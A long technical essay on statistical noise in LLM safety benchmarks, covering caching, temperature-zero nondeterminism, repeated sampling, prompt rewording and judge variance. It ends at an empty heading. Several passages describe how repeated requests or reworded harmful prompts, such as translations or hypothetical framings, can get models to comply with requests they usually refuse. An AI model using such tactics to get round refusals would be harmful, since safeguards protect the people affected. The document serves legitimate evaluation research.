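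Replaying answers from their cache could also preserve a flaw. The cache key contains the paper's ID, the type of prompt, the classifier's label and the model's name. Some prompts also contain the classifier's numerical scores, which can change when the classifier is retrained, even if the label stays the same. By this description, the cache could return an answer given to a slightly different prompt. A replay would reproduce the published tables exactly, including the effect of any such mix-up.

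The 600 runs include three random seeds for training the classifier, but the key contains no seed. Whenever the classifier gives a paper the same label under all three seeds, the language model's answer is the same stored text. The runs therefore provide little information about how much the language model's answers vary. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha say they could not study this variation because they used temperature zero.

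### Old answers and parallel requests

Mnimi has a similar weakness if the software doesn't record requests exactly. Dai and colleagues note that the design works only if the same prompt and settings always produce the same record. If a test program inserts the current date into every prompt, for example, a replay the next day will find no match and generate new answers.

Mnimi also relies on users to delete old answers. If they don't, they may replay answers from an outdated model or mix answers from two versions when they extend a list. Suppose a tester stores five responses per prompt in January, the provider updates the model under the same name, and the tester adds five more in June. If the update halves the harm probability of the risky prompts, the true rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, but the expected rate across all ten responses is 3.75%, which is wrong for both versions. Cache Saver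 has the same problem, because Potamitis and colleagues assume that the prompt and settings fully determine the distribution of answers. Testers can avoid mixing versions by starting a new store for each dated version of a model.

Most test programs send many requests at once to save time, but Dai and colleagues leave safe parallel use of the store to future work. If two parts of a program request the next unused answer at the same moment, both might get the same one, and the tester would count a copy as a new observation. Cache Saver prevents this by locking a prompt's list of answers while one request uses it. It also sorts simultaneous requests into a fixed order so that each gets the same answer on replay, but this is guaranteed only if all the waiting requests fit into one batch.

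## Temperature zero: why the same request can still get different answers

Even at temperature zero, a model's answer to the same request often changes between runs, and occasionally the safety label changes with it. In principle the text should be identical every time, because the model always picks its most probable next word-piece, and running a benchmark twice would be pointless. Even when the text doesn't change, the tester has only one answer per prompt, which may not be typical of the product that people use.

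### How server load changes the text

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on the order of the terms. For example, a machine that rounds to three significant digits after every step can get two different totals for 1,230 + 4 + 4 + 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230. The same happens with each remaining 4, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two halves of the list separately, it gets 1,230 and 8, and their sum, 1,238, rounds to 1,240. The exact total is 1,242. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, has a more extreme example, in which eight numbers that should add up to zero gave 102 different totals when shuffled.

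A language model adds long lists of numbers to generate each token. A graphics chip performs many additions at once, but according to Thinking Machines, the operations that generate text rarely combine the results in whatever order they finish. The company therefore rejects the common explanation that this varying order is why a model's answers differ. When it multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on one chip, the result was identical every time.

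The number of requests that the server processes together, known as the batch size, does vary. In a large batch, each processor core can handle one request's whole sum. In a small batch this would leave cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the subtotals, as with the two halves in the example above. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users of a provider's service cannot see or control. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would give the same answers, but each user sends only a few of those requests.

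These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which word-piece the model picks next when two candidates are almost equally probable. Each later word-piece depends on the ones before it, so two answers that differ at one point can differ in everything that follows.

Thinking Machines demonstrated this by requesting 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 word-pieces. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence for the company's explanation.

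The answers in this test were 1,000 tokens long. A two-sentence refusal has far fewer places to diverge, so repeating a request in a safety benchmark could produce far fewer distinct texts.

Batch-independent computation is slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-independent versions. Thinking Machines had put little work into optimising it, so the gap may shrink.

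### Whether a prompt cache can do the same

A provider's prompt cache could also change the order in which the software adds numbers. Thinking Machines gives the example of software that processes word-pieces in blocks of 32. If 80 word-pieces are cached and 48 are new, and the software handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. Without the cache, the same 128 word-pieces fill four blocks. Grouping the numbers differently could change which of two nearly tied word-pieces the model picks. Software can avoid this by arranging the cached and new values in one sequence before it adds anything.

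Anthropic says that a response is the same with or without its prompt cache. At temperature zero, this would be literally true only if its software takes a precaution of this kind. Thinking Machines did not measure how many answers a prompt cache changes. The number is probably small, since a cache affects answers through the same rounding differences as batch size.

### Whether the safety label changes too

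A model can reword a refusal without becoming less safe, so a change in wording matters to a safety benchmark only if the label changes too. Larsen compared the five answers each model gave to each of the 876 harmful prompts at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers for 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The two models refuse about equally often, so the gap may have more to do with how long or how standardised their refusals are. Larsen thinks rounding in batched processing probably causes the answers to vary, but did not test this by switching to batch-independent computation. Labels changed for far fewer prompts than wording did (5.1% for Llama and 9.2% for Qwen), and the judge caused some of the label changes.

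To isolate the effect of batching, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compares labels for the same prompt under different batch conditions, always at temperature zero. The four studies it combines use safety items, such as harmful requests and jailbreaks, and capability items that test knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. If batching merely disturbs answers in general, safety and capability labels should change about equally often.

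The first study covered three small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and 31,410 scored answers. Labels from an automatic scorer changed for 0.51% of the safety items and 0.14% of the capability items, which suggested that refusals were especially likely to change. But when a reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes, only 17 were real. The others were scoring mistakes, such as treating a reworded refusal as a different decision.

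This correction lowers the rate of change for safety to about 0.16%, almost the same as the uncorrected rate for capability. The scorer may therefore have caused most of the gap. The corrected figure is approximate because only one person did the review.

The second study extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records, and the gap disappeared. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The rate for safety items ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. The type of alignment training did not predict how often a model's labels changed, but the models whose wording changed most also tended to change labels most (a correlation of 0.91). Some correlation is inevitable, because an automatic pattern-matching scorer can change its label only if the text changes. Kadadekar again used such a scorer, but without the manual correction, so the true rates could be well below the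 reported ones.

In the third study, Kadadekar tested whether safety depends on which other requests share the batch, and found no overall effect across 14,250 records and five mixtures of requests. But the study could reliably detect only a difference of 4.7 percentage points or more, almost thirty times the corrected rate from the first study, so it would have missed an effect of the size already observed. The null result is weaker still because Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

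This third study found only 31 changes, 28 of them from safe to unsafe. The 15-model study found the opposite tendency, with 159 answers changing from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. There is thus no good evidence that batching generally makes models more or less safe.

For the last study, Kadadekar took 55 items whose scores had changed earlier and ran them again in two ways on the same type of server. With the standard software, 22 items changed label and 25 changed text, but with batch-independent computation, no labels or text changed. Since nothing else differed, batch-dependent computation must have caused these changes. Kadadekar chose items that had changed before, so 22 in 55 is not an estimate of how often labels change in general. The result also covers only three small models and one version of one program, so large commercial models could behave differently.

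The effect on a benchmark's score is modest. Two responses to a prompt with harm probability p get different labels with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance between responses. So if two runs disagree on 0.16% of labels, W is 0.0008, and the spread between runs of a 200-prompt benchmark is about 0.2 percentage points. For the most fragile of the 15 models, it would be about 0.8 points. Both are below the 1.12 points in the running example, where the model samples its answers at random. But one changed label moves a 200-prompt score by half a point, so a tester can't expect two runs at temperature zero to match exactly.

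Kadadekar recommends testing refusals under the batch setting the product uses. Companies that run their own servers can do this, but outside testers who reach a model through a provider usually can't.

### Models without a temperature setting

Testers can no longer set the temperature to zero on many current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting from any request that uses reasoning, the hidden working a model does before it answers. Developers cannot turn reasoning off for two of the models listed there, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to leave out temperature and two related settings, though its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) imply that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, still accepts temperatures other than the default. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*,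 the gateway accepts a request that contains a temperature but ignores the setting.

The table shows the position in November 2026.

| Model | What happens if the tester sets a temperature |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Supported only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Some values return an error |
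| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can return an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter | Ignored |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accepted |

If a gateway ignores the temperature setting without returning an error, the tester's records may state "temperature 0" for answers that the model sampled at random. A cache that relies on the setting, such as lmms-eval's newer one, would make this worse by classifying such an answer as deterministic and replaying it in later runs, although the model could have answered differently.

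Testers can set the temperature of the three OpenAI models in the second row to zero only by turning reasoning off, but GPT-6.1 Terra reasons by default. Testing it at temperature zero would therefore cover a configuration that many users never use, and a model may well decide differently about a harmful request when it reasons first.

The change affects judges as well as tested models. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, points out that testers can no longer set the judge's temperature to zero, the usual remedy for inconsistent verdicts, when the judge is Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. Testers who use such models have to accept random variation and measure it with several responses per prompt.

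### One repeatable answer is still one answer

Batch-independent computation makes every rerun identical, so the tester has only one observation per prompt, however many runs there are. The same is true when a response cache supplies every answer.

Repeatability doesn't make an answer correct. In the Feynman test, the batch-independent software produced one text where the standard software had produced 80. Thinking Machines notes that calculations which repeat exactly on one system may give other values on different hardware or with a different software version, so another chip could produce a different text. Two laboratories could therefore get different scores for the same model, even if each laboratory's score is perfectly stable.

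A larger problem is that most products don't run at temperature zero. Suppose the first word-piece determines whether the model refuses, and the risky prompts in the running example now have a 40% chance of a harmful answer at the product's normal temperature. The product's overall harmful-response rate is then 4%. At temperature zero the model always starts with a refusal, because that is more probable, so the benchmark result is 0%. A user who requests five answers at the normal temperature would get at least one harmful answer on 9.2% of prompts.

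Testing at temperature zero can also overstate the rate of harmful answers. If each risky prompt has a 60% chance of getting a harmful answer, the product's rate is 6%, but at temperature zero every risky prompt gets a harmful answer and the measured rate is 10%.

Rerunning the test at temperature zero on ordinary, batch-dependent software does not solve this problem. The texts can differ only where two word-pieces are nearly tied and the batch size determines which one is chosen. The 80 texts about Feynman all began with the same 102 word-pieces. Many refusals are shorter than that, so the model would often have refused or begun to help before the texts diverged. A tester who counts five such texts as five fresh responses will underestimate how much the product's answers vary.

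Temperature zero is the right choice if the product uses it. It is also useful for finding faults in a test program, particularly when computation is batch-independent, because then any change in the text must come from a change in the model, the request or the system that runs the model.

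## Four models, 876 harmful requests, twenty answers each

At temperature zero, a repeated request usually gets the same label. Most products sample their answers at random, so testers need to know how many prompts get mixed labels and how many answers to collect per prompt. Larsen's *The Instability of Safety*, the source of the twenty-answer tally in the first section, covers both. The abstract of its October 2026 revision recommends collecting more answers per prompt at higher temperatures. This is sensible for studying individual prompts, but testers who want to estimate the harmful-response rate usually gain more from adding prompts.

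### Measuring stability

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, named a different dataset, BeaverTails. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). The five attempts used different seeds, the numbers that start the software's random choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

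Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's twenty answers that have the most common label. The prompt in the first section drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones, so its index is 9/20, or 0.45. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8.

The index measures consistency, not safety. One request for copyrighted text drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones, for an index of 0.50. Another drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, for a higher index of 0.55, although the model refused it far less often. A prompt that the model fully complies with all twenty times has an index of 1.

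The table shows the results for the four models. The flip share is the share of prompts whose twenty answers did not all get the same label.

| Model | Flip share | Mean stability index | Prompts with an index below 0.8 | Responses that are refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 0.965 | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 0.944 | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 0.938 | 12.0% | 81.3% |
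| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 0.938 | 11.8% | 92.5% |

Gemma is the most stable model and also refuses least often. Larsen suggested in the first version that there may be a tradeoff between stability and caution, but four models are too few to show this. The other three also have nearly equal stability indexes, even though their refusal rates range from 79% to 93%.

### What the flip share depends on

These flip shares combine answers from four temperatures. If a model always refused a request at temperature zero and always complied at 1.0, the prompt would count as a flip, even though users of a product with a fixed temperature would never see the decision change. Benchmarks normally use one temperature, so the revision's figures for each temperature are more relevant. At temperature zero, an average of 7.8% of prompts got more than one label across five answers, partly because of rounding differences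 and inconsistent judging. At temperature 1.0, the average was 19.4%.

The flip share also depends on the number of answers, because each extra answer is another chance for a different label to appear. In the running example, where 10% of prompts are risky and draw a harmful response half the time, the expected flip share is 9.4% with five answers and 10.0% with twenty. For a model that responds harmfully to every prompt 5% of the time, the expected share rises from 22.6% to 64.2%. Part of the gap between Larsen's figures for one temperature and for all four therefore comes from comparing five answers with twenty. Flip shares from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same number of answers per prompt.

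The flip share also depends heavily on the choice of labels. With three labels, it averages 24.9% across the four models, including prompts that drew only refusals and partial answers. Most benchmarks have just two labels. When Larsen merged the three labels into two, the flip share fell to 17.8% with partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% with partial answers counted as refusals.

Many of the prompts that were most unstable for Llama ask for song lyrics or passages from books, a pattern Larsen found after the experiment by searching the prompts for keywords. A model may quote a few lines and summarise the rest, which a judge could reasonably call partial. Prompts with obviously dangerous words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable than others (a correlation of 0.18). A tester whose benchmark covers only violence or weapons may therefore see fewer flips than Larsen did.

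Larsen also considers users who repeat a request until the model complies. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, 454 (13%) produced full compliance at least once. For these combinations, the average number of requests needed had a median of two, and it was five or fewer for 69% of them. Larsen concludes that repetition can get a model to comply even with requests it usually refuses. But half of these combinations produced full compliance at least half the time, so even a single-response test would have had at least an even chance of finding each of them. The 454 also include any combinations in which the model complied fully every time.

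### Does one answer give the right label?

To find out how many answers a tester needs, Larsen drew a few at random from each prompt's twenty, for Llama 3.1 8B only, and checked whether their most common label matched that of all twenty. One answer matched 92.5% of the time, three about 95% and ten about 98%. Within a single temperature, one answer matched 98.7% of the time at zero and 90.3% at 1.0.

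For one answer, this equals the mean stability index. If 11 of a prompt's 20 answers have the majority label, an answer picked at random has that label 11 times in 20.

The reference label comes from the same answers that Larsen is testing, which makes the agreement too high. Suppose a model's answers to a prompt are equally likely to be safe or harmful. Neither label is then correct, and a new answer would match either one half the time. But in a sample of twenty, chance usually puts one label ahead, and an answer picked from that sample matches the leading label 59% of the time on average. With five answers, the number at a single temperature, the average is 69%.

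A larger problem is that a majority label can hide a minority of harmful answers. The copyright request with 10 refusals has "refuse" as its majority label, although the other 10 answers gave at least some of the text. Larsen's method treats those 10 answers as misclassifications, but they accurately show what the model does.

Deciding each prompt by majority vote can therefore make the harmful-response rate less accurate. The table compares the expected results of majority voting in the earlier case, where the risky prompts draw a harmful response 40% of the time and the true rate is 4%.

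| Answers per prompt | Agreement with the true majority label | Expected rate by majority vote | Expected rate by averaging all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 96.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Using more answers per prompt improves the agreement but moves the voted rate further from the true harmful-response rate. With enough answers, every prompt would count as safe and the voted rate would be zero. For high-stakes decisions, Larsen recommends voting, but a tester who wants to measure the harmful-response rate should average the answers instead.

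The 7.5% misclassification rate for single answers also overstates the error in a benchmark's overall score, because some prompts happen to get a worse answer than usual and others a better one, and these errors largely cancel out. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0–4.3% of verdicts changed between runs at temperature zero, but the changes nearly cancelled out in the totals.

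The first version of Larsen's paper recommended at least three answers per prompt at any temperature, and the conclusion of the revision still does. The revised abstract instead scales the number with temperature, which fits the data better, since one answer at temperature zero agrees with the rest 98.7% of the time. Both recommendations aim to label each prompt reliably. The numbers may not apply to other tests, because Larsen used only small models and direct requests, and notes that larger models or jailbreaks could give different results.

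### The case for one answer per prompt

In the running example, a tester who can collect 1,000 responses could ask 1,000 prompts once each or 200 prompts five times each. The standard error is 0.69 points with the first design and 1.17 with the second, so the 95% intervals are about ±1.4 and ±2.3 points. Treating all 1,000 answers in the second design as independent would wrongly give a standard error of 0.69.

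Adding prompts makes the rate more precise than repeating answers does on any benchmark whose prompts differ in risk, because repeated answers reduce only W (the variance between responses to the same prompt), not B (the variance between prompts). Miller calls adding questions the simplest way to reduce the variance.

How much repetition can help depends on the ratio of W to B. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this ratio on a programming benchmark with 16 models, 99 problems and five runs at a temperature of 0.3. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. Models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation for repetition to average out.

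In the running example, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 31%. The limit for a real safety benchmark could be lower or higher, depending on how many prompts get mixed answers. Zhou and colleagues warn that provider caching would break their assumption that runs are independent, and they did not check for caching. If a cache had returned some of the same answers, W would look smaller than it is, and repetition would seem less useful than it is.

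Messing compared the two approaches on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls first on more questions and then on different wordings of the instructions.

### When repeated answers are worth having

This argument assumes that new prompts cost nothing, but someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of answers per prompt:

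K = √(W/B × cost of a new prompt / cost of one answer).

In the running example, W/B is about 1.1, so five answers per prompt is the best choice if a new prompt costs about 22 times as much as an answer. The budget for 200 prompts with five answers each would then cover only about 234 prompts with one answer each, and the standard error would rise from 1.17 to 1.42 points. If the benchmark is fixed, the tester cannot add prompts but can still collect more answers to each one.

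Repeated answers also help more when comparing models. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between repeated answers usually matters more than the choice of questions, because a hard question tends to be hard for both models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between a typical pair of models had to be 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging several answers reduced this to 2–4 points.

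The running example shows why. If a tester compares two versions of the model whose harm probabilities match on every prompt, B cancels out. The standard error of the difference is 1.58 points with one answer to each of 200 prompts, and 0.71 with five. A thousand prompts with one answer each would also give 0.71. In this case, repeating prompts is therefore as effective as adding new ones, and it avoids the work of writing them. Wang's evidence comes from tests of ability, but the same reasoning applies when a developer tests whether an update made a model less safe.

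A tester who cares about particular prompts has to repeat them. In the example, a tester would miss a risky prompt half the time with one answer, but only 3% of the time with five. For the same number of answers, though, testing more prompts can reveal more weaknesses. A thousand prompts asked once would include about 100 risky ones and expose 50 of them, while 200 prompts asked five times would expose about 19. The first design gives the developer more failures to study, but it can't be used to estimate how often each one recurs or the any-of-5 rate.

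Broadwater (2026) argues in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks can fail at quite different rates when testers ask each prompt many times. His "shallow" test took three answers per prompt at temperature zero, while his "deep" test took between 20 and 100, at three temperatures. The tests also scored answers differently. The deep test counted every answer not labelled safe and coherent as a failure, including gibberish. The models' failure rates may therefore differ because of the temperature or the scoring, not only the number of answers.

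A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), states that shallow testing "substantially underestimates operational risk". It does underestimate the chance that a user who asks repeatedly will see at least one failure. But using one answer per prompt makes the estimate of the average failure rate noisier without biasing it downward. In a preliminary experiment with 100 answers per prompt, Broadwater found an average failure rate of 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. This average rose much less than Larsen's flip share, which more than doubled between temperatures zero and 1.0.

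Broadwater also checked that his answers were not copies, and reports exactly 100 "unique" samples for every combination of prompt and temperature. "Unique" could mean 100 different texts, which would be surprising at temperature zero, where Llama gave Larsen five identical answers to most prompts. It could also mean 100 separate records, in which case the check could have missed a response cache returning the same text 100 times. Recording the source of each answer, model or storage, would have shown whether any were copies from a cache.

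A tester can combine the two designs by asking most prompts once and a random subset twice. In the running example, if 200 of the 1,000 prompts are asked twice, about 10 should get a different label the second time, which gives a rough estimate of W. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar pilot with two or three runs, and consider measuring these variances a better reason to repeat prompts than getting a more precise score.

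### Changing the words instead of asking again

If a tester can't find new requests, rewording the existing ones may reveal more than repeating them. Zhou, Yao and colleagues, an overlapping team, tested this in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (August 2026), using 370 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. They put each request to five commercial and open models in its original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect or hypothetical form, always at temperature zero.

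They first sent the original wording to two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, five times each. None of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe, although 98% of DeepSeek's repeated answers differed in wording. When they reworded the requests, 5.4% to 13.0% of the 370, depending on the model, were safe in the original form but unsafe in at least one other. Among those that were safe at first, the range is about 6% to 15%.

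Larsen found that an average of 7.8% of prompts changed label at temperature zero, while Zhou and colleagues found no changes. Larsen tested smaller models, used three labels instead of two, which gives answers more ways to differ, and ran the judge at a temperature of 1.0 instead of zero. Zhou and colleagues also used only four categories of request (physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violence), which exclude the copyright requests that were very unstable in Larsen's data. Any of these could explain the different results, but neither study separates their effects.

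The comparison also favours rewording because temperature zero removes most of the usual variation between answers to the same prompt. At a product's usual temperature, repeating the original wording could expose some of the same failures. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling would add to the failures they found.

They call the original wording an "optimistic" estimator, but it is optimistic only as an estimate of the share of requests that are unsafe in at least one of the five forms. That share can't be lower than the original's, just as the any-of-k rate can't fall as k grows. For comparison, the table gives the average rate over the five forms, calculated from their results.

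| Model | Unsafe in the original wording | Average over five wordings | Unsafe in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 25.1% |

For three of the five models, the original wording gives a higher rate of unsafe answers than the average across all wordings, so it makes them look less safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows most clearly how the average rate differs from the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer. Including the other wordings lowers its average rate by about a third but nearly doubles that share.

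Some of the lower rates may come from changes in meaning. The judge found that only 82% of the indirect versions kept the original intent, compared with 92–94% of the other rewordings. Excluding the versions that changed the intent made little difference to the combined results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of requests with at least one unsafe answer fell from 27.8% to 25.9%. Rewording also made the models refuse between 6% and 18% of 250 harmless prompts that they had answered before, so it can make refusals either more or less likely.

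On average, testing one wording found 53% of the requests that were unsafe in at least one of the five wordings, testing two found 73% and testing three found 85%. These figures depend on the chosen wordings, three of which came from the same machine-translation tools. A tester who uses several wordings should still average the results for each request before computing the standard error, as with repeated answers.

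## Judges that grade the same stored answer differently

When a tester generates a new answer for each run and has a judge label it, a change in the label can come from the model or from the judge. To isolate the judge's effect, the tester generates each answer once, stores it, and sends the same text to the judge several times with the same instructions. Any change in the label then comes from the judge.

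This fixed-response test measures J, the variance between verdicts on the same response. As with the variance between responses, J is half the pair disagreement rate. Suppose two gradings of 200 stored responses disagree on 8. The pair disagreement rate is then 4%, J is 0.02, and each regrading typically gives a score about 1 percentage point (the square root of 0.02/200) from the average over many regradings.

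The ordinary standard error for a single run already includes judge noise. This noise matters more when a tester compares two sets of instructions on the same stored responses, or when a single verdict decides whether a system passes.

### A judge with no temperature set

aisev is a free program for testing the safety of AI systems, which the Japan AI Safety Institute released in September 2025. Japan AISI (2026) presents it as a practical way to apply the institute's guides on safety evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The intended users are companies that develop or run AI systems.

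In June 2026 Tamba audited the program's code and found that it called the judge without setting a temperature or a seed. The provider then applied its default temperature of 1.0, so the judge sampled its verdicts at random. On responses near the line between pass and fail, disagreement on a single item reached about 50% over 20 runs. Passes and failures on that item were almost evenly split, whether the figure counts disagreeing pairs or runs outside the majority, so a company that ran the test once would have got its result on that item by chance.

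Setting the temperature to zero reduced changes in verdict but did not eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls to judges from two providers, under five sampling settings. Even under the strictest setting, which allows only the most probable token at each step, 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items changed verdict. Server load can cause such changes by altering the rounding in the model's calculations.

Tamba tested only seven items, chosen because they were borderline, so the result can't be used to estimate how often verdicts change across a whole benchmark. If these were the only borderline items among 200, the unstable share would be 0.5% to 1%. Even for borderline items, two in seven would be compatible with a true unstable share of about 4% to 71% if the sample were random. The missing temperature setting is a firmer finding because anyone can check it in the code.

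Many testers can't make this correction. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) catalogues 205 models, of which 33 offer no control over temperature and another 25 don't accept a seed.

Where a judge does accept a temperature setting, that setting can greatly affect how much its scores for the same response vary. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 fixed responses with different levels of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, five times each at three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The rank correlation between the judge's average scores and the intended sycophancy levels stayed at about 0.88.

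That steady correlation is only partly reassuring for safety testing, because it was calculated from averages of five scores, for responses from three widely separated levels. A benchmark usually takes one verdict per response, so a response close to the threshold doesn't benefit from averaging.

*Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the marking of programming homework. Each judge marked the same work by 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 at temperature zero gave 65.2% of the students the same total every time. GPT-5, which accepted no temperature below 1, did so for only 13.0%. The models differ in other ways too, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to temperature. A total also changes whenever any part of it does, so these figures are lower than they would be for a single safe-or-harmful label.

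### Three ways to count the same changes

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran the fixed-response test on a much larger scale, with judges that compare the quality of answers rather than their safety. In a pilot, Ayyagari stored two models' answers to 50 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of requests from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared each pair of answers ten times at temperature zero, choosing one or declaring a tie.

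The judge gave mixed verdicts on 10 of the 50 prompts, so the flip share was 20%, but the pair disagreement rate was 6.4%. The pair rate is lower because some pairs of runs still agree on a prompt with mixed verdicts. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and if one run differs from the other nine, only 9 of those pairs disagree. On the ten prompts with mixed verdicts, an average of 32.2% of pairs disagreed. No pairs disagreed on the other 40, so the rate across all 50 prompts was 20% × 32.2%, or 6.4%.

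In the pilot, the judge's verdict changed between runs on 20% of items. Ayyagari writes that the judge "returned a different verdict on 6.4% of items", but 6.4% is the chance that two runs disagree on an item picked at random. Ayyagari makes this distinction correctly in the main experiment.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses "flip rate" for a third quantity, the share of runs whose verdict differs from the majority. The table compares the three measures on one item with ten verdicts and two possible labels.

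| Split of the ten verdicts | Counts towards the flip share | Pair disagreement rate | Runs outside the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | No | 0% | 0% |
| 9 to 1 | Yes | 20% | 10% |
| 7 to 3 | Yes | 47% | 30% |
| 5 to 5 | Yes | 56% | 50% |

The pair disagreement rate is the most useful measure for calculating uncertainty, because it gives J directly and doesn't tend to rise as the tester adds runs. The flip share rises with more runs, but testers can use it to see how many items have a doubtful label.

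Yagubyan had two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each at temperature 1.0. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the majority verdict, but the rate varied widely between pairs. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict on 10. Each judge also had 8 pairs on which more than a fifth of runs went against the majority.

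Two features of the design probably raise these figures. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, which are hard to rank. The experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the judge's input was not fixed. GPT-4o-mini tended to pick whichever answer came first, so some of its changed choices may reflect the order instead of random variation.

### Unstable verdicts, mostly stable rankings

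In the main experiment, Ayyagari had ten models answer all 500 Arena-Hard prompts and all 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, another test of answer quality. Each judge compared every stored answer with a fixed reference answer ten times at temperature zero. The table shows the pair disagreement rates and how often two runs of the same judge produced different top fives on Arena-Hard.

| Judge | Pair disagreement, Arena-Hard | Pair disagreement, AlpacaEval 2 | Pairs of runs with a different top five |
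|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Incomplete | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 38% |

The range from 0.13% to nearly 10% combines results from two benchmarks, but within each, the noisiest judge's rate is about 40 times the least noisy judge's. A tester therefore can't use a noise estimate from a study of another judge.

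The overall results were much more stable than the individual verdicts, because chance errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. No model switched between beating the reference answer and losing to it in any run of any judge. Each judge also ranked the same model first every time.

The last column doesn't follow the order of the other two, because changes in the top five depend on how close the fifth and sixth models are as well as on the judge. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but the fifth and sixth models were nearly tied, so a handful of changed verdicts was enough to swap them. The range of 36–56% reflects different ways of breaking exact ties. Gemini changed its verdicts far more often but kept the same top five throughout.

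Ayyagari also counted the neighbouring pairs in each ranking that were too close to call. With Gemini as judge, there were 6 such pairs out of 9 on Arena-Hard. Removing the judge's noise from the calculation still left 6, because the choice of prompts alone made those pairs uncertain. Judge noise therefore added little uncertainty to the overall ranking beyond what the B term already contributed.

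These rates may not apply to safety benchmarks. Choosing the better of two competent answers is often a close decision, whereas a plain refusal is easy to label. But labeling a partial answer to a dangerous request can be as hard as choosing between two competent answers.

### Identical answers to harmful requests

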